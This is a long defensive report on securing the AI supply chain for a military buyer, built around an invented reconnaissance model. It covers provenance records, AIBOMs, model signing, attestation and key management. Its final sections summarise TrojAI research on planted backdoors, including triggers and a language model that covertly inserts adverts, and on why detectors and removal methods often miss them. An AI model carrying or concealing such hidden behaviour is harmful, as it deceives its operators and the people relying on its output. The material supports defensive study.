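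### What a useful record contains

The record needs the exact version and hash of the base model and of every file made from it. A name is not enough, because suppliers often give a compressed or converted copy the same name as the original.

The record should give each dataset's source, collection date and filtering rules. A data seller can change how it cleans its images without telling anyone, so two purchases of the same product may contain different images.

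The record then lists each training step in order, with its settings, dates, software and hardware, and the people who carried it out. Some models have several parents, each of which needs its own record. For example, a student model depends on its teacher as well as its data, and developers can merge finished models into a new one.

The test results should include those for versions the contractor trained but rejected. Cesarano and Monperrus count the pass mark as part of a model's history, because changing it can change which version reaches the customer even if the data and training stay the same.

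Staff have to record all this as it happens because nobody can regenerate a lost training log, whereas a software company can replace a lost build log by running the build again.

### Bills of materials

The software industry already has a standard form for part of this record, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components and the components inside them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the latest official guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, on 29 July 2026 with the NSA, the FBI and 15 foreign bodies, replacing a 2021 version. Under this guidance, an SBOM should give each component's producer, name, version, licence, hash and relationship to other components. Suppliers should issue a new SBOM with every release, in a machine-readable format. The two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX,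 have both added fields for models and datasets.

Under the CISA guidance, an author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. A buyer should treat these answers differently, because a supplier that withholds a component's source may agree to show it to a cleared reviewer, while one that doesn't know the source has not kept track of what went into its own product.

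An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) may leave out files that contain no code, possibly including a model's weights and training images. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes a similar idea for semiconductors, the hardware bill of materials, which could cover AI accelerators.

The main official guidance on AIBOMs comes from the cyber security agencies of the G7 countries. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025) outlined the idea in June 2025. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an AIBOM in seven categories: the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for a model includes its hash, training, known weaknesses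 and lineage (any earlier model that developers fine-tuned or imitated to make it). An entry can list several companies as producers, so the reconnaissance model's entry would name both the base model's developer and the contractor.

The guidance also distinguishes the author of the list from the producer of the component. This matters when a contractor describes a base model by copying the developer's web page, because the contractor's signature adds no new evidence about the model.

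The G7's minimum elements for a model's record are voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts them with the EU's AI Act, whose similar requirements will bind companies once in effect. But the act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military use, so a defence buyer needs to require the record in its contract.

### A record for the reconnaissance model

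Suppose the contractor fills in a record for the reconnaissance model. In the table, "check" means the army can confirm the entry for itself, "word" means it has to take the word of whoever supplied the entry, and "lost" means nobody can now recover the information. All the details are invented.

| Item | Contractor's entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Version 2.1 of an open-weight image model, with its hash | Check, against a copy from the developer |
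| Pre-training data | About 400 million captioned web photographs, collected in 2024 | Word of the developer |
| Original web pictures | The developer kept the addresses but deleted the pictures | Lost, where the pages have changed |
| Base model's training | The developer's own data centre; 11 engineers had access | Word of the developer |
| Fine-tuning pictures | 20,000 from two sellers and the army's drones, with a hash for each | Check |
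| Origin of the sellers' pictures | 14 sites, 2023 to 2025 | Mostly word of the sellers |
| Labels | Five cleared staff corrected boxes that another model had drawn | Check, by labelling a sample again |
| Model that drew the first boxes | A hosted commercial model, version not recorded | Lost |
| Fine-tuning | Settings, dates, the army's random seed, two named engineers | Check the result by repeating the training; word for the names |
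| Choice of version | The best of four; the contractor deleted the others | Word for the scores; lost for the deleted weights |
| Compression | Tool, version and settings | Check, by repeating the step |
| Software | 640 packages with exact versions and hashes | Check |
| Hardware | Serial numbers in the ground station; type of accelerator used in training | Check for the station; word for the training |
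| Test results | Found 91% of vehicles in the contractor's trial | Check, on the army's own pictures |

The army can check most of what the contractor did, but very little of what happened before the contractor downloaded the base model. The contractor does not know that history either, so the army has to ask the developer or choose a base model with a better provenance record.

Compression is one of the easier steps to check. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating training from the steps that give the same result every time, such as preparing the data and compressing the weights. A second party can repeat those steps and compare hashes, leaving less of the process to take on trust.

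A model with a lost provenance entry may still be acceptable. Nobody can find out which version of the hosted model drew the first boxes, but people can redraw them from scratch, and the contractor can retrain on the new labels. The deleted pre-training pictures are a more serious loss. If a researcher later reports that certain web addresses served poisoned pictures in 2024, the developer can tell whether it used those addresses but not which pictures it received.

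### How complete published records are

Public records fall well short of this example. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected details of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used a free tool to build an AIBOM for each model from what its developer had published, then scored it for completeness. The average score was 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7.

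Even that average overstates how well the models are documented, because every model received all 20 points for the required fields, which cover basics such as the list's own serial number. The average model earned about six of the 30 points for training data, limitations and test results.

The tool found a named dataset for 38,542 models, or 39%, and training settings for about 25%. It found a licence more often, for 73%. The score measures only whether a field has an entry, so an entry could be false or incomplete. The tool may also have missed datasets that developers mentioned only in ordinary text. The 39% is therefore a rough guide to how often a buyer could begin to trace the data, and a buyer could trace it all the way to its origin less often than that.

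Links between models are even harder to trace. Cesarano and Monperrus report that repositories and tracking software record these links only partially, and that bills of materials usually describe single items without connecting them. They also cite earlier research that found provenance details on Hugging Face were often incomplete and rarely signed. The G7 entry for lineage would help only if developers filled it in and each parent model had its own record.

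The Oxford study of March 2026 suggests that buyers already act on such doubts. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance, which is five people if all 18 respondents answered. The study recommends AIBOMs as a defence against both poisoned data and poisoned models. This is only partly right, because an AIBOM will not reveal poisoning, though it can greatly shorten the search once somebody suspects a particular component.

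The multinational guidance on AI supply chains published by New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to require an AIBOM and an SBOM and to keep them up to date. It recommends a registry of the exact model versions that staff have tested and approved, and suggests writing audit rights into contracts. For the reconnaissance model, an audit right would let the army send someone to read the training logs behind the entries it now has to take on trust. The right would have to extend to the base model's developer, and an army can rarely arrange that when the contractor downloaded the model from a public website.

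### What defence buyers require

The US Congress has moved towards such records for military AI but does not yet explicitly require them. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for AI. The policy must cover model tampering and supply chain attacks and set standards for testing and auditing. Congress also asked for a report by 31 August 2026 on the department's existing practices, including its use of models from foreign countries of concern.

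The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and include it in the rules for defence contracts. The framework must address counterfeit parts, data poisoning and tampering. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the requirements will also become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the scheme under which the Pentagon assesses its contractors' security. Congress required a progress report after 180 days but set no deadline for the framework.

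Section 1513 is mainly about protecting source code, weights, training data, training methods and the software used to evaluate a model. A provenance record should cover much the same things, but a contractor could protect its training data perfectly and still refuse to tell the army what the data contains. A buyer who wants the record should therefore ask for it separately, even after the new rules take effect.

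The defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 was still unfinished in mid-October, although *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee, *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Both would work better with good provenance records. For example, a unit that receives an incident report has to know whether it uses the affected model or one derived from it.

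A separate Senate bill by Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require more disclosure from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to report who has access to their models' weights and training, along with any sabotage or unauthorised access. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of weights.

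The bill targets the largest AI companies, four of which received Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. The reconnaissance contractor would probably fall below the threshold, and the developer of its open-weight base model might have no Pentagon contract. The 90-day interval would also be too long for a model that changes every month, so the army would still need a new record with each version.

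NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists traceability among its principles of responsible use, but that principle does not specify which entries a contractor should fill in. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since endorsed both the G7 list and the multinational guidance. A British project team can therefore copy an agreed set of fields into its contract instead of inventing its own.

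### Objections and replies

Developers have real reasons to keep training data secret. Cesarano and Monperrus mention trade secrets, licences that forbid disclosure, and the risk of greater legal liability. A supplier that had to publish everything might turn down the contract or describe its data so vaguely that the record was useless.

An army does not need the supplier to publish the full record, however. The supplier could show it to a few cleared reviewers, or leave a sealed copy with a third party who would open it if a dataset came under suspicion. Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed statements that confirm particular facts about a model's origins without revealing the rest. If a supplier still withholds essential details, the CISA guidance allows the buyer to treat the list as incomplete.

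Making the list costs less than finding out what belongs in it. Erfan and colleagues produced nearly 98,000 lists automatically, but the tool could not supply facts that developers had never published. Reconstructing a dataset's history after training is slow and sometimes impossible, so the army should specify, before work begins, what the supplier must record. Record-keeping will be hardest for small firms, and one of them may own the only good pictures of a particular vehicle. In that case, the army could pay for the record-keeping, which would be cheaper than losing the supplier.

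Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh slower AI development against the security benefit, and to fit its requirements to the task. A full provenance record is justified for a detector whose output can lead to an attack, but not for a program that sorts leave requests. For monthly updates, the contractor can reuse unchanged entries and add the new data, hashes and test results.

A supplier can also complete a provenance record without checking the entries, and a buyer who looks only at the completeness score will reward it for doing so. The army can guard against this by testing the record before an emergency. Its staff could pick a dataset at random, ask the contractor which delivered models depend on it, and ask to see the logs behind a few entries. If the contractor takes three weeks to answer in an exercise, it will probably take as long during a real compromise. L-3 Communications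 could not tell Senate investigators which military systems contained its suspect parts, and an exercise like this would have exposed that gap earlier.

The last common worry is that a detailed list helps attackers. It gives an intruder the exact software versions, and therefore the known flaws to try, but an intruder can often identify common software in other ways. For an army, leaking the dataset entries is more serious. The contents of a military training set are much harder to guess, and an enemy who read the entries could learn which vehicles rarely appear in the detector's training data.

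The CISA guidance lets suppliers restrict who sees a list, as long as authorised recipients can get it promptly and load it into their security tools. The entries on military training data should have the same classification as the data, and the integrator may need only the software entries. The army should keep its own copy outside the supplier's network, so that someone who breaks into that network cannot alter the army's record of a model already in service.

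## Attestation: proving what was delivered and what is running

Much of a provenance record depends on trusting the supplier. Attestation can replace some of that trust with evidence, but people use the term for three different things: a supplier's signed statement about its practices, a digital signature on a model file, and a hardware report of the software a processor has loaded. A contract should specify which it requires, because a supplier could otherwise meet a demand for "attestation" with only a signed statement.

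### Suppliers' statements about their own practices

The US government tried to make such statements a condition of sale. After the SolarWinds compromise, a presidential order of May 2021 called for better software security. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to collect a statement from each of their software suppliers declaring that it followed NIST's guidance on secure development. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that the rule covered firmware, operating systems and cloud services as well as ordinary programs. If a supplier could not sign, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product.

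CISA's standard form, the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), came out on 11 March 2024. Agencies then had three months to start collecting it for critical software and six months for other software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Approves Final CISA Secure Software Attestation Common Form* (2024).

The final version was milder than the drafts. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*, the chief executive could delegate the signature to any employee with authority to bind the company. The supplier had to tell agencies holding its form if the statement stopped being true. But the form exempted other companies' components, including open-source ones, even when they were part of the product. The reconnaissance contractor could therefore have signed it without vouching for the open-weight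 base model or a library such as LiteLLM.

OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the earlier rules "unproven and burdensome" and objected that they ignored insecure hardware. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Each agency must now keep an inventory of its software and hardware and write its own assurance policy to suit its risks. It may still use the form and may require a bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, that list should describe the live system.

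Not everyone in industry welcomed the change. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written for the software industry group SAFECode, Lipner did not find the form especially burdensome. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices NIST recommends.

The form gave agencies a named person to hold responsible for a false statement, but little evidence about any particular product, because an honest officer can sign without knowing that an intruder is inside the build system. An army can still require such a statement by contract. It should extend the wording to training data and model weights, drop the exemption for other companies' components, and ask to see the records behind a few of the claims.

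### Signing a model file

A signature concerns one delivery instead of the company's general habits. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains the main format for signing models. For the reconnaissance model, the process would go as follows:

1. The contractor's software computes a hash of every file in the delivery, including the weights, any adapters, the settings and the code that loads the model.
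2. It writes the file names and hashes into one list, called a manifest.
3. The contractor signs the manifest with its secret key and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The army checks the signature with the contractor's public key, which it obtained by another route.
5. The army computes the hashes again from the files it received and compares them with the manifest. If any file differs, is missing or does not appear in the list, the army rejects the delivery.

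*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends one manifest for the whole collection of files because separately signed files can get out of sync. It also advises developers to sign the model as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter it between training and publication.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the tools in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the format in June. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and OpenSSF says Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the format. A base model from elsewhere may still arrive unsigned. If so, the army can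 sign the copy it has tested, which protects the model from then on but establishes nothing about its past.

The army should check a model's hash before every use, so the speed of hashing matters. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who sabotaged its internal models, a threat that a single check on delivery would not address. The paper found that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion parameters. At that rate, a model a hundred times larger would take about 43 minutes, though hashing its files in parallel would shorten this. The paper's own system hashes the weights on the accelerator as they load, and ran up to 269 times as fast as the processor-based method used for comparison.

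A supplier can also sign claims about a model, such as what data it was trained on or how it scored on a test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has edited it since. If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI says, buyers can stop trusting whoever signed it. That helps with the next delivery but not with a model already in service.

### When the signed file is not the one that runs

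The ground station runs a compressed copy of the weights, so a signature on the full-size model does not cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed language models on Hugging Face and found that none had published records complete enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and get an identical file. The usual file format has no place to record the compiler and its settings, which affect how the software rounds numbers.

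Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce compressed files from four collections that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they could not match any of the files in the main 4-bit format. Seven of eight files matched bit for bit once they added details the publishers had left out: one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe.

The contractor could sign the compressed file, but the army would then know only who made it, not whether it came from the approved weights. The provenance record should allow the army to repeat the compression, which requires a full record of the software used. Without that record, the army can compress the approved weights itself. Liu and Tsai examined language models, so the missing details may differ for an image detector.

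### Hardware reports

Headquarters may need to know what a distant ground station is running. It cannot rely on the station's ordinary software to report this, because an intruder who has altered that software can also alter the report. Some processors support confidential computing, which keeps a program and its memory in a protected area separate from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor can produce a signed report of what that area contains.

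**Measurement.** As the protected area starts, the hardware hashes each component before running it and adds the result to a running total. If cₙ is the next component, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values together, then the total after n components is

Mₙ = H(Mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(cₙ))

Changing any component, or the order in which they load, changes the final value.

Headquarters sends the station a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the measurement, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing a report from before the alteration.

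Headquarters uses the chip maker's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then compares the measurement with the value it obtained by loading the approved software on a reference machine. It can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only if the two values match.

A report on the start-up software does not necessarily cover the weights. The army should have the measured software hash the weights as they load and include the hash in the report. The accelerator is a separate device and needs its own report. Firmware updates change the expected value, so the army has to recalculate it after each one, or its staff will get used to ignoring mismatches.

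More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked confidential computing for AI fourth in importance among areas needing work (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Priorities*). Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors, in some recent cases by physically tampering with the machine. Intel and AMD have fixed some flaws but say their protection does not cover such physical attacks. The army should therefore give little weight to an attestation report from a ground station that it cannot physically guard.

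### Unchanged but unsound

Signatures and hardware reports can show that a model is unchanged since someone approved it, but not that it was sound when approved. The altered SolarWinds update carried a valid signature, and a hardware report would have confirmed that customers were running that update. Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned training data can leave no obvious trace in the finished system.

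Researchers have responded by trying to extend the proof back into training. They mainly try either to make training repeatable by others or to produce a mathematical proof that the trainer did the calculation as declared.

#### Repeatable training

Two honest runs of the same training job normally produce different weights because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Accelerators split long sums among thousands of small units, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that the order can vary between machines and sometimes between runs on the same machine.

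The company Gensyn removed this variation for a whole training run of a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). It fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of every random number, so different makes of processor and accelerator give identical results. Gensyn published the data, the code and regular snapshots, along with a hash for each step, so anyone with an ordinary computer can replay a step and compare the outcome.

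Training Open-1B took 29.5 days on 48 accelerators and ran about five times slower than it would have with standard software. Partly because training was so slow, Gensyn used only about a tenth as much text as the developers of a comparable model, and Open-1B scores worse on benchmarks.

One person cannot replay the entire run, which had roughly 85,000 steps, judging by its 400 billion tokens and 4.7 million tokens per step. If auditors replayed 1,000 steps at random, they would have only about a 1.2% chance of including a particular altered step. Gensyn hopes many volunteers will together cover the whole run, but a classified model would have no such volunteers. The auditors also depend on Gensyn's arithmetic library, which the company describes as proprietary.

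Some researchers accept small differences instead of requiring an exact match. TAO, a system in the survey, sets a permitted range for each operation and refers disputed results to a committee. This avoids most of the slowdown, but an alteration within that range can go unnoticed. Liu and Tsai tried statistical comparisons on compressed files and missed one targeted change, so they base their own proposal on exact matching.

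Exact repetition is more practical for fine-tuning. The reconnaissance contractor trains on only 20,000 pictures, so even five times the normal cost would be modest. With repeatable software, the army's second team could repeat the training and compare hashes, a much stricter test than checking whether two detectors behave alike. But Gensyn built its tools for language models, so the contractor would need an equivalent for image models.

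#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. A vendor could in principle use one to prove that it trained a model as promised while keeping its data and weights secret. The cost is the obstacle. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compared earlier systems with their own:

| System | What it establishes | Largest model in the comparison | Cost |
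|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training of a simple statistical model | About 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, after about an hour of preparation |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training that followed a stated privacy method | 41,000 parameters | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million parameters | 5.5 minutes per step |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million parameters | About 15 minutes per step |
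| zkLLMPoT | A test result, not the training | 13 billion parameters | About 2 minutes, after preparation |
| Open-1B, for comparison | Repeatable training, without secrecy | 1.6 billion parameters | About five times normal training |

Kaizen would need about 2.4 years to prove as many training steps as Open-1B took if it proved them one after another, even for a model less than a hundredth of Open-1B's size.

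Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving a model's test score instead. The trainer first commits to a fixed set of weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the trainer proves what score those weights achieved. This order stops the trainer from adjusting the model to suit the test. The method could help an army evaluate a closed model whose vendor will not hand over the weights, but the vendor sees the questions, so the army can use them only once. The published times are totals from separate measurements of the main components on artificial data, rather than timings of one complete proof.

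*Training Witnesses* (2026) cites a June 2026 paper in which Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue that zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training is possible. The training proofs compared by Liang and colleagues are still far from that scale, so a buyer deciding in 2026 should not count on a supplier to provide one for a frontier model. Even a perfect proof, like repeated training, would not rule out poison in the declared data.

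### Keys on an isolated network

The security of all these signatures depends on who controls the secret keys. The developer, the contractor and the army should each have their own. The army signs a model after testing it, and the ground station should accept only models with the army's signature. A thief who stole the contractor's key could then send the testers a false delivery but could not put a model straight into service. The army can keep its key in a device that signs files without releasing the key, and require two officers to operate it.

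Many developers now use Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates and records signatures in a public log. CoSAI favours such certificates because attackers can steal long-lived keys. It cites SolarWinds as an example, although the attackers there did not need a stolen key.

An isolated network cannot reach Sigstore's public log. Maruseac and colleagues designed the OpenSSF format to work with private key systems and private copies of Sigstore, so an army can run its own copy. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a message to a security mailing list, does not regard Sigstore's central log as a major problem, because outside monitors can watch it. Outsiders cannot watch a log on a classified network, so the army should assign the monitoring to a unit that does not control the keys.

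Josefsson thinks that getting the right public key to the people who need it is a bigger problem, and that newer signing tools no longer address it. An army has an advantage here because it can install the key in each ground station before issuing the equipment.

Replacing keys is harder. The army can keep one master key offline and use it only to approve working keys, which it changes on a schedule or after a suspected theft. Couriers then take the new public key and a list of withdrawn keys to each station. A station that has not received the list will still accept a stolen key, so headquarters has to know which stations are up to date. Headquarters also needs a dated record of everything each key signed. Without it, headquarters could not tell genuine approvals from forged ones and would have to retest every model.

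**Old signature methods** have to be removed once they become weak, because a verifier that still accepts them can accept forgeries. The Flame espionage program, discovered in the Middle East in 2012, spread partly by posing as a Windows update with what looked like a valid Microsoft signature. Its makers had exploited MD5, an old hash function. Researchers had shown in 2008 that MD5's weaknesses made it possible to forge a certificate, but one Microsoft service was still issuing certificates that used MD5.

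Most current signatures face a similar problem, since a large enough quantum computer could forge them. The NSA wants US national security systems to sign software and firmware only with quantum-resistant methods by 2030. A ground station may stay in service well beyond that, so before buying one, the army should check that staff can replace its verification software. To switch methods, the army has to re-sign every model in service, deliver the new verification software, and then turn off the old method, because an attacker can choose the weaker method if a station accepts both.

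### Claims and evidence for the reconnaissance model

| Claim | Evidence | What the army still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor works securely | An officer's signed statement, with records for a sample of the claims | The officer's honesty and knowledge of the company |
| The base model is the version the developer released | The developer's signature, or a hash obtained directly from the developer | The developer, its staff and its control of the key |
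| The fine-tuned weights came from the listed pictures | A second team repeats the training, with an exact match if the software allows it | The pictures, the labels and the base model |
| The compressed file came from the approved weights | The army repeats the compression and gets the same hash | The compression software |
| The delivered file is the one the army approved | The army's own signature, checked at every loading | The officers who hold the key and the testers who approved the model |
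| The ground station is running that file | A fresh hardware report that includes the hash of the weights | The chip makers and whoever guards the station |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | None of the evidence above | Everyone who shaped the weights before the army signed them |

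## Red-teaming and inspection for hidden behaviour

Signatures and hardware reports cannot show that a model is free of hidden behaviour, so testers have to look for it. In black-box testing, they give the model inputs and study its outputs. For the reconnaissance model, this means showing it thousands of pictures and checking the boxes it draws. If testers hold the weights, they can also use white-box inspection, which means looking for statistical oddities in the weights or recording which parts of the model respond to a picture.

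The largest public trial of such methods is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started work in 2020 on how to tell whether a model has a backdoor when someone else trained it and the training data is unavailable. Military buyers face the same problem.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

Research teams built the detectors, and a separate group led by NIST built models for them to examine. According to Reese and colleagues, the group made 19,264 models over more than two dozen rounds and put backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged in size from simple networks for classifying files to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The group left out models with poor accuracy, because a detector might otherwise identify the compromised ones by their poor accuracy alone.

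In most rounds, NIST published one set of models with the answers and withheld two others. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on machines with no outside connection, so nobody could inspect the withheld models by hand. A team could test its detector on the first withheld set about every 12 hours. The second set made it possible to check whether a team had learned anything about the first from repeated attempts. The researchers checked this in one round and saw no sign of it, but several detectors did much better on the published models than on the withheld ones. Later rounds had fewer published models, sometimes only one clean and one compromised, because a real buyer will not have hundreds of labelled examples.

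The choice of score also affected what the teams worked on. Early rounds heavily penalised detectors for confident mistakes. One team achieved the best score in a round with a detector that gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92, although another submission was better at telling clean models from compromised ones. The programme then adopted AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen compromised model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A buyer who writes a detection score into a contract should expect suppliers to optimise for that score too.

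### The two main approaches

**Weight analysis** looks for the changes that planting a backdoor makes to a model's weights. Researchers take many models known to be clean or compromised, calculate statistics such as the spread and largest values of their weights, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier does not need to run the suspect model, so it is usually fast. One version took about ten minutes to check all the models in a malware-detection round, but 34 hours for a round of object detectors. The classifier gives only the probability that a model has a backdoor and does not show what the backdoor does.

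**Trigger inversion** starts from a wrong answer and searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give that answer repeatedly. If the search finds one, testers can apply the change to new pictures and watch the model fail, which is much harder for a contractor to dispute than a probability. The search takes far more computing and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew.

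The table gives the highest AUC they report for each approach in a selection of rounds.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
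| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Not reported | 1.00 |
| Language models, October 2024 | Below 0.6 for all detectors | Below 0.6 for all detectors |

The object detectors are the closest match to the reconnaissance model. One form of weight analysis scored 0.96 on the first set of detectors and at most 0.56 on the second, about six months later. An army that had chosen this method because of the first result would have been close to guessing on the second set.

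Weight analysis was easier when the compromised models came from one known base model, because researchers could examine how each model's weights differed from the base model's. This is another reason to ask the contractor for the exact base model. The comparison will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. Compression can change the weights in ways that hide a backdoor or resemble one, so the army should inspect the full-size weights as well as the compressed ones.

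### Where the detectors failed

Detectors often did poorly outside the round they were built for. When the testers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two, some that had done well in their own round did badly, though one team's detectors carried over better with each round. Moving a method from images to language took substantial new work.

Detection accuracy also varied with how the suspect model was trained, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The army can use the settings in the contractor's provenance record to train practice models that resemble the delivered one, then measure how well its chosen detector works on them.

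The language-model results show that a perfect score can be misleading. In April 2024 the best detectors made no ranking errors on the 12 withheld models. The backdoors in that round linked fixed phrases to fixed replies, and the models had learned the phrases so thoroughly that they often completed one after seeing its first word. In October, when the hidden behaviour changed the content of a reply instead, no detector reached 0.6. One altered model, for example, answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product in fresh wording.

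Even for fixed phrases, the April result depended on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers later ran the four best detectors on language models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied greatly and at worst fell to about the level of guessing. The same kind of check on an earlier round of question-answering models found a median drop in performance of less than 0.05, so the problem does not affect every type of model equally.

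Reese and colleagues say the programme did not adequately cover areas including larger frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents. Armed forces are now putting these models on classified networks. The TrojAI scores are more relevant to a narrow vehicle detector, but even there the army should use them only as a guide to which methods to try.

### Accidental flaws and false alarms

Detectors also wrongly flagged clean models. In most of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These models had often been through more adversarial training, which is meant to harden a model against misleading inputs. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same one of 11 possible datasets.

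Some clean models have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. The researchers searched for small patches that would make image classifiers fail, and found clean and compromised models similarly vulnerable. Planted triggers differed mainly in their reliability. They almost always worked, while no patch of comparable size worked more than 80% of the time, excluding searches that had rediscovered a planted trigger. High reliability therefore suggests that a weakness was planted deliberately, but isn't proof by itself.

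An enemy can exploit an accidental flaw as well as a planted one. If testers find a marking that makes the reconnaissance model miss tanks, the army has good reason to reject the model even if it doesn't know how the flaw got there. It does need to know the cause to decide whether to keep buying from the contractor.

False alarms matter most when few models are compromised. Suppose an organisation checks 1,000 models, 10 of which are compromised, with a detector that catches 90% of compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones:

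Compromised models flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9

Clean models flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

Share of flagged models that are compromised: 9 ÷ 58.5 ≈ 15%

About 85% of the alarms are false, even though the detector sounds accurate, so an alarm justifies investigating a contractor but not accusing it.

A pass is more informative in this example. About 941 models pass, only one of which is compromised, so passing lowers the chance that a model is compromised from 1% to roughly 0.1%. That holds only if the 90% figure applies to the kind of backdoor the attacker used. If the detector flags models with that backdoor no more often than clean ones, a pass leaves the chance at 1%.

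A second detector would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, about 77% of the models flagged by both would be compromised, though requiring both to agree would miss two of the ten compromised models. But many of TrojAI's clean models were each wrongly flagged by several teams, so the benefit would probably be smaller. It makes more sense to follow an alarm with a different kind of evidence, such as a trigger shown to work or a suspicious group of images in the training data.

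### Attempts at removal

TrojAI also asked teams to remove backdoors without ruining the models. It scored them by fidelity:

Fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × P₁/P₀

A₀ and A₁ are the backdoor's success rates before and after treatment, and P₀ and P₁ are the model's ordinary performance before and after. A score of 1 means the backdoor has stopped working and the model's ordinary performance has not dropped.

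The results for image classifiers were encouraging. The best method in the final report scored at least 0.94 and left the backdoor working about 7% of the time. A simpler method, which deletes some of the weights, scored only 0.52. It also cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%, so an army that used it as a precaution could badly damage a model that had no backdoor.

Language models were much harder to treat. NIST's *mitigation llm instruct oct2024* describes a round with two published models and 21 withheld ones. In a late 2024 leaderboard reproduced by Reese and colleagues, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the backdoors still worked about 66% of the time after treatment. Another team reduced that to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-choice knowledge test, the same as guessing.

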